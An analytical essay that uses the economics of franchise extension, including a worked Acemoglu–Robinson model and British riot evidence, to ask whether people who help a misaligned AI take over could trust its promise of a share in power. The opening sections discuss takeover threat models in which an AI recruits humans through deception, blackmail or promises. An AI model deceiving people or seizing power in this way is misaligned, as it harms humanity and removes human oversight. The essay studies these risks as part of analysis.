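# The Threats That Made Elites Share Power, and Whether Human Helpers of a Victorious AI Would Have Any

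## Elite promises, mass threats and the helpers of an AI takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. For example, a customer-service program meant to solve complaints might learn to mark them as solved instead. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a far more capable misaligned AI that tries to take power from humanity, and some authors expect that it would recruit people to help. Cold Takes' essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists manipulation, deception and blackmail as possible methods, along with sincere promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do". The recruits would rent property and servers for the AIs, where nobody else could easily switch the machines off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more powerful recruit, a dictator who advances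 the AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

Human helpers are people who knowingly assist a misaligned AI in taking power in return for a promised reward. People whom the AI tricks or blackmails are not helpers. A helper is like a bank clerk who gives burglars the vault code for a share of the haul. The reward considered here is a lasting share in ruling after the takeover, which is about the largest reward an AI could offer.

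A clerk who helps burglars open a vault before they pay him is vulnerable, because they no longer need him once it is open. His main protection is that he can still go to the police. A person who helped an AI win would have no police to go to, so they would have to judge beforehand whether the AI would keep its promise after its victory. Judging whether the AI is lying is only part of this, because it could make the offer sincerely and later find that it gains nothing by keeping its promise.

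### Why the history of the vote is a precedent

No one has yet bargained with an AI that later took power, but strong groups have given power to weaker ones. The best-known case is franchise extension, which means giving the vote to people who did not have it. An elite is the small group that holds political power and decides whether to share it. In a tennis club, the elite might be three founders who set the fees and choose who may join, and they would extend the franchise by letting every paying member vote at the annual meeting.

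Britain is the usual example. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 492,700 to 806,000, according to *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005). Spychal (2026) calculates in *How many people could vote in the UK* that even in 1847, at most 16.6 percent of adult men were on the register, and probably nearer 15 percent, since some men qualified in several constituencies. A second act in 1867 raised the electorate from 1.36 million to 2.48 million. The third, in 1884, still left out about 40 percent of men and all women, according to UK Parliament's *Third Reform Act 1884*. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men only in 1928. Tibbott's *The Representation of the People Act 1928* reports that about five million women joined the electoral roll that year.

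At each step, the people who already had power passed the law themselves. No one had defeated them in a war, and they still controlled the government, the army and most of the property. No later Parliament took the votes back. This history looks relevant to someone weighing an AI's promise because a stronger party gave up institutional power and the concession lasted. Such concessions did not always last elsewhere. France gave the vote to all men after the revolution of February 1848, but restrictions introduced in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them.

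That French figure comes from the work that made the precedent famous, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In it, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution, and because the poor would not have believed a promise of money from rulers who kept all the power. They quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in the 1832 reform, telling Parliament that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that he opposed universal suffrage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written when Acemoglu and Robinson shared the economics prize with Simon Johnson, describes their theory as the standard framework for studying how political and economic development are connected. This shows the theory's influence but leaves open how well it fits any particular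 reform.

The British case only loosely resembles the bargain between an AI and its human helpers. British workers were a large, hostile crowd, and the elite conceded while the danger was fresh. An AI's helpers would be few and friendly, and they would expect their reward after the danger to the AI had passed. The precedent can still be useful, but only if we know which features of the British case led the elite to concede.

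### Power on paper and power in fact

De jure power is decision-making authority granted by institutions, such as a vote or a seat. The tennis club member has it through their vote at the annual meeting. De facto power is the ability to harm others or force an outcome, whatever the law says. In politics, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, a group can revolt, use arms, hire mercenaries, win over the army, or stage protests that are peaceful but damaging to everybody. At the club, the members who sweep the courts and run the summer tournament have de facto power because they can stop turning up, and the club's rules didn't give them this power and can't fully remove it.

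De facto power tends not to last. People out in the street are away from their jobs and families, and sooner or later they go home. Groups that temporarily have such power therefore try to turn it into de jure power. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that even soldiers do this. The Chilean army overthrew an elected government by force in 1973, and Augusto Pinochet, who led the regime, rewrote the constitution in 1980 even though he had the army behind him. In their reading, he wanted the army's power written into the rules because he could not count on the circumstances that had made the coup possible to recur whenever the army needed them.

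The weakness of promises between unequal parties is called a commitment problem. A promise fails to persuade because the promiser will gain by breaking it later. Suppose the club's volunteers threaten to walk out a week before the tournament, and the founders promise lower fees next year. Once the tournament is over, the founders have no reason to cut the fees. The volunteers can see that in advance, so the promise doesn't persuade them to stay, even if the founders mean it at the time.

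They would be persuaded by a promise that the founders could not easily break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls the commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A vote at the annual meeting comes closer to this than a promise about fees, because founders who want more money must now win a ballot. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' simplified version of the theory, an elite extends the franchise only because nobody would believe a lesser promise, and it would never do so if it could bind itself to future payments.

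Members of a tennis club can at least sue founders who break their promises. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that commitment problems are especially severe in politics because no third party stands above the state to enforce its agreements. The same would be true of an AI that had replaced the state.

The last of these terms is leverage, the ability to make a ruler so much worse off, by withdrawing something or resisting, that the ruler acts differently. If the club has a waiting list of two hundred people willing to sweep the courts, the volunteers can still walk out, but they have no leverage, because the founders will not change the fees to stop them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic study of whether people and AI will go on benefiting each other, traces human leverage to two sources. Either the AI depends on something that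 people supply, or people can impose losses on it that are large compared with what it can produce.

Mohseni warns that bargaining protects a party only down to what it would have if the talks broke down. When the other side is strong enough to do damage, that can be far less than the party had before the two sides met. A helper's protection therefore depends on how well off the AI would leave them if the two fell out after the victory, not on how well off they are today.

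### Three questions that are often run together

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to poorer men because they feared revolution. They explain votes for women differently. The suffragettes organized demonstrations and bombings, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think these seriously threatened revolution, and they attribute the reform mostly to changed attitudes. So even the leading advocates of the threat explanation do not claim that every extension of the vote required a threat.

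An elite that makes a concession under threat could in principle take it back once the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson's original model does not show why concessions last, because it assumes that voting rights, once given, cannot be withdrawn. They defend this assumption in a footnote, arguing that although coups do happen, it is relatively difficult to shut people out again once they have the vote and parties have formed. That is plausible for Britain but wrong for France in 1850.

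British history provides little evidence about what happens to a concession when the people who received it can no longer do harm, because that condition never arose there. The men who gained the vote in 1867 may have stopped rioting, but they went on working in the mills and paying taxes, and they could have rioted again. A right that survives while its holders are quiet might not survive once they are helpless, so even many cases of the first kind are weak evidence about the second.

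An AI that needs people has a reason to offer them a great deal, so its helpers might do quite well on the first question, but they would have trouble with the other two.

### What the victory assumes

A victorious AI is a misaligned AI that human groups and rival systems can no longer stop or remove. No AI system has reached this position, so the victory is hypothetical. The definition is strict because the helper's prospects change a good deal if either of its two assumptions fails.

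One assumption is that no human group can reverse the takeover. Cold Takes uses "defeat" in a similarly complete sense, for a situation in which people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Even then, a few people might still cut a cable or burn down a warehouse. Whether that would give them leverage depends on how much the AI would lose.

The other assumption is that machines can do the work that people did. An AI might win every fight and still need crews to run the power stations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a rogue AI would have to rely on people, and on human industry for its energy and hardware, until robots were as dexterous and as common as humans are. Until then, some people would have a good deal to withhold. According to Mohseni, the dependence would end once AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain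 for computing. Mohseni's argument assumes that this will happen, but Mohseni allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

Mohseni's model shows how much depends on assuming both that an AI needs nothing from humans and that it does not care about them. If such an AI gives up a share *x* of all resources, it loses that share of its output. If it refuses and a conflict follows, it loses a fraction γ of its output to the damage humans can do. It will therefore never hand over a share larger than γ. Suppose, for example, that people need 5 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Then they must be able to destroy more than 5 percent of what the AI could produce, or it will accept no deal that leaves them that well off. γ also shrinks as the AI grows, because the same act of sabotage destroys a smaller share of a larger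 total. This calculation is for humanity as a whole, and the helpers would be only a small part of humanity.

The calculation leaves out any reason the AI might have to keep its word voluntarily, and it does not show that a stronger party always takes everything it can. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues against that view. It assumes that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity, with no outside enforcer, and compares what such an AI would gain by trading with people and by stealing from them. Unrestrained theft drives people to flee, which leaves less to take later. Even people who cannot flee can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which makes robbing them unprofitable. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it requires an AI that wants what people make. Under the second assumption, the AI's own machines can make it, so people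 who threaten to stop working can be replaced, like the volunteers at the club with the waiting list.

People could lose their leverage without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments and companies gradually replace human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, until the state has little need of its citizens and little to fear from them. No AI offers anyone a deal in that scenario. The case of a person who helps an AI take over is narrower and in one way stranger, because the helper can see the loss of leverage coming and is asked to bring it about.

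## Why a fleeting threat can win the vote when a constant one may not

The volunteers at the tennis club could frighten the founders only in the week before the tournament, so a promise of lower fees next year did not persuade them to stay. If the founders had needed them every Saturday, breaking the promise would have left the courts unswept by the weekend, so the volunteers could reasonably have accepted it and left the club's rules alone. A group that can do harm only once in a while therefore has reason to hold out for the vote, while one that can do harm often may end up with only money.

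Acemoglu and Robinson built their model of franchise extension around this difference. In the model, *q* is the threat frequency, the chance that revolt is feasible in any given period. They conclude that a high *q* makes elites less likely to extend the vote.

Most other theorists expect the opposite. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, reviewed theories in which popular unrest leads autocrats to share power, and found that most of the theorists expected reform where people without political rights could organize most easily. Ruth Collier, for example, argued that labor unions were critical in bringing down undemocratic regimes because they can mobilize their members. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that elites give way out of fear, but they think elites can concede less when the threat keeps coming back.

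### The players and the order of moves

The model has two players, the elite and the poor. The poor are more than half the population, so if everyone could vote, the median voter (the one in the middle when voters line up by the tax rate they want) would be poor.

Everyone owns some wealth and uses it to produce income. A unit of wealth produces *A* in the market and a smaller amount, *B*, at home. A farmer might earn more by selling wheat than by growing vegetables for the family, but the government can't tax the vegetables. It taxes market income at a flat rate and divides the proceeds equally among everyone.

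This limits the tax rate. If the rate is *t*, a unit of wealth in the market leaves its owner with (1 − *t*)*A*, while the same unit at home yields *B*. The two are equal when *t* is (*A* − *B*)/*A*. At any higher rate, people would move all their wealth home, leaving nothing to tax. This maximum rate limits both what the poor can vote themselves in a democracy and what a frightened elite can pay them in a single period.

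At the start of each period, both sides learn whether revolt is feasible. The elite then decide whether to extend the vote, and if they don't, they set the tax rate. Next, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate. Finally, people choose between market and home production and collect their incomes.

A revolt gives the poor all the wealth in the country, but the fighting destroys some of it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the surviving share μ. In each period, regardless of what happened in the last, there is a probability *q* that μ is high enough to make revolt worth considering. Otherwise μ is zero, and a revolt would win nothing. The elite have nothing after a revolt, so they will accept almost anything to avoid one.

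### The threshold, with numbers

Let *A* be 1 and *B* be 0.5, so that no tax can usefully exceed 50 percent. The poor make up 80 percent of the population. Average wealth is 1, but each poor person owns 0.4, which leaves 3.4 for each member of the elite. When revolt is feasible, 48 percent of the wealth would survive it. People discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so an income of 1 next period is worth 0.9 to them today, and an income of 1 in this period and every later one is worth 10.

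If the elite never concede anything, a poor person earns 0.4 each period, which is worth 4 in total. A revolt would leave 0.48 to be shared among 0.8 of the population, or 0.6 each per period, which is worth 6 in total. The poor will therefore revolt unless the elite offer them something worth at least 6.

Democracy is worth more than that to the poor, because they would be the majority and would vote for the 50 percent tax. Each poor person would pay 0.2 and get back 0.5, which leaves 0.7 per period, or 7 in total. The vote therefore prevents the revolt, but it is expensive for the elite. A rich person's prospects are worth 22 under democracy, compared with 34 if the elite never pay anything.

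The elite would prefer to keep power and hand out money until the danger passes. The most they can hand out in one period is what the same 50 percent tax raises, which gives each poor person a gain of 0.3 after subtracting the tax that person pays. A single payment therefore raises the value of a poor person's position from 4 to 4.3, which is far too little.

But the elite can also promise to pay again each time revolt becomes feasible. The poor can believe this promise because the elite would lose everything by breaking it. They can't believe a promise of payments in quiet periods, when the elite could stop without immediate danger, so the promise is worth less than democracy by the value of those missing payments. All future periods together have a weight of 9, which is the earlier 10 minus the current period. A fraction 1 − *q* of them will be quiet, and a poor person loses 0.3 in each.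 The total loss is 9 × 0.3 × (1 − *q*), or 2.7(1 − *q*), so the best promise the elite can make is worth 7 − 2.7(1 − *q*).

If revolt is feasible in one period out of five, *q* is 0.2 and the promise is worth 4.84. The poor would do better by revolting, so money alone can't prevent a revolt. If it is feasible in four periods out of five, the promise is worth 6.46 and the poor accept it. The elite don't need to pay the full amount. A tax of about 41 percent in each threatened period lowers the promise's value to exactly 6 and leaves a rich person with 26, instead of 22 under democracy.

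The threshold, which Acemoglu and Robinson call *q*\*, is the frequency at which the best promise is worth exactly as much as revolt. Here that means 7 − 2.7(1 − *q*) = 6, which gives about 0.63. For other numbers, let *H* be average wealth, *h* a poor person's wealth, λ the poor share of the population and β the discount factor:

- Value of revolt: μ*AH* / [λ(1 − β)]
- Value of democracy: [*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H*] / (1 − β)
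- Value of the best promise: the value of democracy minus β(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*) / (1 − β)
- Threshold: *q*\* = 1 − [*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H* − μ*AH*/λ] / [β(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*)]

The elite pay in threatened periods and stop in quiet ones whether *q* is 0.2 or 0.8. A higher *q* does not make them more honest, but it leaves the poor with fewer quiet periods and therefore less need of a vote to protect them.

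The threshold also depends on inequality. If a poor person owned 0.3 instead of 0.4, with average wealth unchanged, *q*\* would rise from 0.63 to about 0.84. A country with a *q* of 0.8 could then no longer prevent a revolt with promises. In a very equal country, the poor would gain too little from a revolt to threaten one, so Acemoglu and Robinson think it might never extend the vote, or might extend it late.

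### What the correction changed

Acemoglu and Robinson originally claimed in their first proposition that whenever *q* is below *q*\*, the elite extend the vote as soon as a threat appears, because the poor would otherwise revolt. This is wrong for part of that range.

Suppose again that *q* = 0.2, and that the poor are sure the elite will extend the vote at the next threat. If the elite refuse to extend it today but offer the maximum payment, the poor can take the money and wait. They get 0.7 today, then 0.4 in each quiet period until the next threat, and democracy after that. Allowing for the delay, waiting is worth about 6.23 and a revolt is worth 6, so the poor would not revolt and the elite could safely refuse the vote.

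But the elite can't always refuse. If the poor knew that the vote would never come, waiting would be worth only 4.84 to them and they would revolt. A stable outcome therefore requires the poor to be unsure whether the vote will come.

Acemoglu and Robinson addressed the problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, a 2018 working paper on Robinson's website. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, traces the problem to the elite's all-or-nothing choice between full democracy and no reform. Full democracy gives the poor strictly more than a revolt would. This extra amount makes waiting attractive and creates a middle range of *q* in which the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random, as a penalty taker varies the side of the goal to stay unpredictable.

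In the example, the middle range runs from about 0.145 to 0.63. At *q* = 0.2, the elite extend the vote in about 64 percent of threats. When they refuse, the poor revolt about 12 percent of the time. Roughly one threat in 23 therefore ends in revolution, whereas in the original solution the elite always prevented revolution. Below 0.145, the original proposition still holds. At *q* = 0.1, the next threat is so far off that waiting is worth only 5.72. The poor would revolt if refused, so the elite extend the vote.

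*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) responded to the correction by letting the elite choose how much power to share. As Paine explains, this removes the middle range. The elite can offer just enough to make the poor indifferent between accepting and revolting. The poor then have no reason to hold out for the next offer, which will also be worth no more than a revolt.

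We can picture partial reform as a guaranteed payment in quiet periods, in addition to the maximum payment in threatened ones. The table shows the smallest guarantee that would prevent revolt in the example, next to the chance that a threat wins the vote when reform is all or nothing. Full democracy corresponds to a guarantee of 0.30.

| Threat frequency *q* | Value of the best promise without reform | Chance that a threat wins an all-or-nothing vote | Smallest guarantee per quiet period |
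|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.57 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 4.84 | 64% | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 5.38 | 17% | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 5.92 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 6.46 | 0% | 0 |

The main conclusion holds in both versions. The more often revolt is feasible, the less political power the elite have to give up when it is, and above *q*\* they give up none. Dower and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that this also holds when the elite can choose any level of representation. But the correction does remove the claim that every threat below *q*\* is certain to win the vote.

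The calculations above also assume that each side responds only to the current situation. But the poor might keep track of payments in quiet periods and threaten to revolt at the next opportunity if the elite skip one. Acemoglu and Robinson work through this case in an appendix and find that it lowers the threshold, to about 0.18 in the example, but doesn't eliminate it. Below that, the elite gain more by keeping their money in quiet periods than they lose by extending the vote when the next threat arrives. So *q* = 0.2, which looked like a clear case for the vote, is a borderline one. At *q* = 0.1, the elite can't buy peace with promises even if the poor remember skipped payments.

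The prediction is about what an elite will do once a threat has appeared. It doesn't imply that countries with rare threats get the vote sooner, because a threat has to arrive before it can win anything. With a *q* of 0.05, the first one takes 20 periods on average. In the corrected example with an all-or-nothing vote, the chance of winning the vote in any given period is highest when *q* is about 0.145 and falls on either side. Dower and colleagues point out that evidence that reforms tend to follow unrest isn't enough to test the prediction, since payments and repression may follow unrest too. A test has to compare places where unrest had been frequent with places where it had been rare, as they then did with records from imperial Russia.

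### Germany, Britain and France

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example compares Germany with Britain and France. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had a strong labor movement and the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democrats. In Britain and France, socialist parties were weak and trade unions mattered little. Yet Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany introduced a welfare state without handing over power. If constant pressure won political rights, we would expect Germany to have democratized first.

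They argue that German workers were organized well enough to threaten the elite again and again, which made the elite's promises believable. British and French workers could not count on another chance to threaten the elite, so they needed the vote. They quote the historian D. G. Williamson, who wrote that Bismarck's welfare program was meant mainly to avoid revolution through timely reform.

The contrast fits the model but is weaker evidence than it first appears. German men over 25 could already vote in national elections after 1870, but the parliament they elected did not have much power. It could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. So the German elite had extended the vote while keeping most decisions for themselves. That is still a refusal to share power, though it is not quite the choice in the model, where a poor majority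 sets taxes as soon as it can vote.

*q* measures how often revolt is feasible, and it is also hard to determine for Germany because nobody observed it directly. Acemoglu and Robinson infer it from the strength of the labor movement. A big party and full union halls show that workers were organized, but not that they could have overthrown the state in most years. A well-organized movement facing a strong army might seldom have had a real chance, so Germany's *q* could have been low.

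*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a study of why capitalism persists that uses the same reasoning about promises, points out that Bismarck used social insurance to prevent unrest while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. The 2000 model does not include repression. If the ban worked, it would have made revolt feasible less often, which in the model would have made Bismarck's promises harder to believe.

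Social insurance also does not fit the model easily, because an elite that keeps power in the model pays in dangerous periods and stops in quiet ones, while social insurance is supposed to keep paying. *Crisis without Collapse* treats the welfare state, like the vote and constitutional rights, as a way for an elite to commit itself. Acemoglu and Robinson come close to this view in their conclusion, where they note that social security programs seem harder to cut than other kinds of redistribution and ask whether governments created them partly for that reason. If so, German workers may have accepted insurance because it was hard to take away, and how often they threatened the elite may have mattered less.

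Acemoglu and Robinson offer a second explanation of the German case in the same article. In a version of the model where the rich grow richer over time, the elite can buy off an early threat because inequality is still low enough. The payments then stop, inequality rises again, and a later crisis forces democracy. They suggest that Germany followed roughly this path, with social reform first and democracy only in 1919, after the army had collapsed. This explanation depends on when the threat came and how unequal the country was, so it could be true even if German workers posed a threat no more often than British workers did.

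The British case is also disputed. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret the statements by Earl Grey that they use to link the 1832 reform to fear of rebellion. The objection concerns only one reform and does not affect the mathematics, but Grey's statements are among their most direct evidence of what a member of the elite was thinking.

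The German case shows that an elite can meet a strong workers' movement with social benefits and keep most of its power. Saudi Arabia, which Paine mentions, similarly responded to the Arab Spring protests of 2011 with a large public spending program and no change to its institutions. Acemoglu and Robinson cite South Korea and Taiwan, which redistributed farmland when revolution seemed possible and did not democratize until much later. South Korea's 1949 reform covered half of the country's agricultural land. These cases suggest that elites can realistically offer material benefits instead of sharing power. They don't establish that elites chose to do so because threats were frequent, and the land reforms suggest they may have had another reason. Land keeps producing for its new owners after the threat has passed, so farmers who receive it depend less on future promises.

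### What the result takes for granted

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player. They justify this by assuming that anyone who stays out of a revolt can be denied a share of the winnings, so nobody gains by letting others fight. They acknowledge that people might also stay home because they expect everyone else to, but they set that problem aside. Treating the poor as one player is a little at odds with their reading of *q*, since they suggest that revolt may be rare because the poor are unorganized. In the model, the poor always act together when revolt is feasible, and organization affects only how often it is feasible.

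In practice, better organization would probably change other things too. For example, a disciplined movement might seize factories with less destruction. If the surviving share in the example rose from 48 to 52 percent, revolt would be worth 6.5 instead of 6, and the threshold would rise to about 0.81. The promise at *q* = 0.8, worth 6.46, would no longer be enough. So a group that became both more frequently dangerous and more effective might win the vote. This makes the common view easier to reconcile with the model, whose prediction holds only if nothing but *q* changes.

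In the model, revolts also always succeed if the poor attempt them when revolt is feasible. The elite therefore have no reason to fight, since any deal is better than losing everything. Paine studies what happens when the outcome is uncertain and sharing power makes the opposition stronger. Seats in a cabinet or posts in the army can help people overthrow the ruler who granted them. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the main offices among three warring parties. The defense minister then used his own troops to attack the government, and won in 1982.

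A ruler who foresees this may prefer to fight early rather than share power, even when a fleeting threat makes promises worthless. In Paine's model, the ruler shares power only if the resulting increase in the opposition's chance of victory, multiplied by the fraction of output that would survive a conflict, is no greater than the fraction the conflict would destroy. Suppose a revolt would destroy a quarter of output and, without power-sharing, the opposition would have a 60 percent chance of winning. If sharing power raised that chance to 90 percent, the ruler would still share, because 0.3 × 0.75 is 0.225, just under 0.25. If it raised the chance to 100 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the ruler would fight.

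The original model also treats political reform as all or nothing, whereas Britain extended the vote in stages. In the model, getting the vote helps the poor only if they become a majority of voters, because otherwise the elite still set taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class would allow for gradual extensions. The version with a continuous choice handles gradual reform more directly, because a partial reform can then have some value.

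The assumption that matters most for an AI's helpers is that the vote is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped it in a companion article, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), in which elites can regain power through a coup. Paine also notes in *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing* (2024) that elites in countries with weak institutions are likely to block promised reforms before they take effect.

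In the original model, democracy is worth 7 only because it continues through the quiet periods. If the elite could cancel the vote as soon as the danger faded and restore it only under threat, democracy would be worth no more than their promise to pay, which is worth 4.84 when *q* is 0.2.

An AI's helpers would be in a more extreme position, because their best chance to do harm comes before the victory. If that chance never returns, *q* is zero from then on. In the example, a promise made with *q* at zero is worth 4.3, the value of a single payment. The poor in the model would rightly reject that promise and insist on the vote, because the elite cannot take the vote back. A helper could likewise demand a permanent share in ruling, but this would work only if the AI could not take that share back after winning.

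## What the historical record shows about revolt and the vote

The threat account predicts that elites will extend the vote when revolt threatens, and that they will concede less power to people who can revolt often. Researchers have tested the link between threats and reform many times. They have studied the second prediction far less, and the main test of it comes from rural Russia in the 1860s.

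Reforms often follow riots, but that alone doesn't prove that the riots caused them. The government may have been planning a reform anyway, or a bad harvest may have both led laborers to riot and turned voters against the party in power. The British reform of 1832 is easier to study because riots broke out in only some parts of England just before an election that was largely about reform, so researchers can compare how areas with and without riots voted.

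### Riots and reform in Britain

In August 1830, farm laborers started three disturbances in Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Over the following months the unrest spread across much of southern and eastern England. Laborers burned haystacks and broke threshing machines, and farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented avenger after whom the Swing riots are named.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, examined whether the riots turned voters toward reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farms, so its voters could see the damage. England held one general election between July and September 1830, before the riots peaked in November, and another between April and June 1831. The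 1831 election was effectively a referendum on the Reform Bill, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

On average, the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Among constituencies with similar voting records, economies and electoral rules, each extra riot within 10 kilometers was associated with a Whig share 0.47 percentage points higher. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots account for about half of the Whigs' gain, although their figures, 5.2 points out of 13.7, come to about 38 percent.

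The constituencies might still have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers often deal with this by using an instrument, something that affects the supposed cause and can influence the outcome only through it. Suppose we want to know whether going to a gym makes people healthier. Comparing members with non-members is misleading, because healthy people may be more likely to join. But if some people live near a gym for reasons unrelated to their health, we can compare them with people who live farther away.

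In the English case, the instrument is travel time from Sevenoaks. Laborers who saw or heard about one riot started others, so the unrest spread along the roads and tended to be worse closer to where it began. Aidt and Franck argue that travel time affected the change in votes between the two elections only through the riots. Their estimates from this method, and from matching similar constituencies with and without riots, are two to five times as large as the simple estimate, which would be enough to explain all of the Whigs' gain. They also found that nearby riots were unrelated to the 1830 result, as expected if the riots caused the later swing, and that riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no detectable difference.

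Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes the conclusion, arguing that the larger estimates are an artifact because the effect of riots varied from place to place and did not rise in step with their number. In Saiegh's view, the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots played a key part in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution moved voters. This objection mainly weakens the larger estimates. The smaller estimate does not use the instrument, so a correlation remains to be explained, but that correlation accounts for at most half of the Whigs' gain.

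The 1832 act gave the vote to middle-class householders and some tenant farmers, but not to the rioters, who were landless laborers angry mainly about low wages and unemployment. In the model, the elite enfranchise the people who threaten them, but here the laborers' threat may have won the vote for others. Aidt and Franck suggest that English voters hoped a limited reform would separate the poor from the radical politicians who might have led them.

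Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied the Commons vote of March 1831, when the Reform Bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. They compared each member's vote with events in his constituency. Rural riots had no detectable influence. Violence in the towns had some, but petitions and peaceful public meetings mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed without these influences, but with a majority of one, even a weak influence could have been decisive.

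It's hard to know whether to count the petitions as a threat. A petition may persuade a politician that a cause is just, but thousands of signatures also show how many people might take to the streets.

The bill still had to get through the House of Lords, which rejected it in October 1831. Grey offered his resignation the following May, and riots broke out in the industrial towns. The king then gave up trying to form a Tory government and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. Threats may have mattered most at this point, but statisticians can't test that with one king's decision. There is some indirect evidence from the bond market. Aidt and Franck report that Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that yields on British government debt, which rise when investors see more risk, went up before the act passed and fell immediately afterwards.

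### What Earl Grey meant by revolution

Osborne checked Acemoglu and Robinson's quotation from Grey against the parliamentary record and found that it joins two statements from different occasions. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as if he had said plainly that he was extending the vote to prevent an uprising, which would have made the statistics matter less. Grey spoke of preventing "the necessity for revolution" in the House of Lords on 22 November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister. Lord John Russell did not introduce the first Reform Bill until the following March. The sentence opposing universal suffrage comes from the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a pro-reform newspaper, a year after the speech. It does not appear in the parliamentary record, although Grey told Parliament much the same thing on other occasions.

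Osborne's main objection is that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not a popular uprising. Just before the famous phrase, Grey said that people who would reject a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform". This sounds like a remark about how far the changes should go. On this reading, Grey hoped a small reform would satisfy the public and end the demand for a large one.

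Osborne's reading seems to me the more natural one for that sentence, but it doesn't show that Grey was unconcerned about disorder.

In the same speech, given in the month when the Swing riots peaked, Grey called reform essential to the "safety of the country". The Whig leaders had favored limited reform long before the riots, partly on principle and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The riots could therefore have helped the bill pass without giving Grey the idea.

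### Threats and mistakes across many countries

Aidt and Jensen studied whether the threat of revolution led to voting reform in Europe from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in other countries, which one country's voting reform is unlikely to have caused. A country's own riots are harder to interpret, because people may riot when reform looks close or when it has stalled. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, reports that they found more franchise extensions after revolutionary events anywhere in Europe. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, combine this work with evidence from Africa and from the 1832 reform, and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically led to pre-emptive reform.

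The European design also has a weakness. News of a revolution may frighten a king, but it also spreads the revolutionaries' ideas, which may persuade some of the elite. Denmark's king accepted a constitutional monarchy in 1848, when revolutions were breaking out across Europe, and we can't tell from the date alone whether he was afraid or persuaded.

Other work that Treisman reviews has mixed results. Przeworski analyzed 348 franchise extensions and found that they were more frequent after unrest. Art examined 16 Western democratizations and found significant evidence that fear of revolution had prompted reform in only two, and ambiguous evidence in three more. These results are compatible, because unrest may make reform more likely on average even if the records of most individual reforms show little sign of fear. Politicians also have reasons not to admit that a crowd frightened them.

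Treisman's own study covers 270 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015. He used more than 2,000 sources to judge whether each ruler had chosen democracy or brought it about by mistake. He counts a choice as a mistake if it left the ruler with worse prospects than some other feasible choice. In 1848, for example, King Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even 50,000 or 100,000 voters to the electorate, and a revolution removed him. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands believing that Britain would not fight, and the defeat discredited military rule.

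Treisman concludes that mistakes probably contributed to about three-quarters of democratizations. Explanations in which rulers choose democracy fit far fewer cases. The ranges in the table reflect eight definitions of democratization, and a case can fit more than one explanation.

| Explanation | Average share of cases | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to redistribution, to prevent revolution | 5% | 4–6% | South Africa, 1994 |
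| Winning votes for the ruling party | 5% | 3–8% | Britain, 1884 |
| Motivating citizens to fight | 5% | up to 8% | Italy, 1912 |
| Reducing patronage | 2% | 1–2% | Ottoman Empire, 1876 |
| Compromise between deadlocked groups | 16% | 12–24% | Colombia, 1956–58 |
| At least one of the above | 29% | 22–39% | |
| At least one mistake by the ruler | 74% | 67–85% | Argentina, after the Falklands War |

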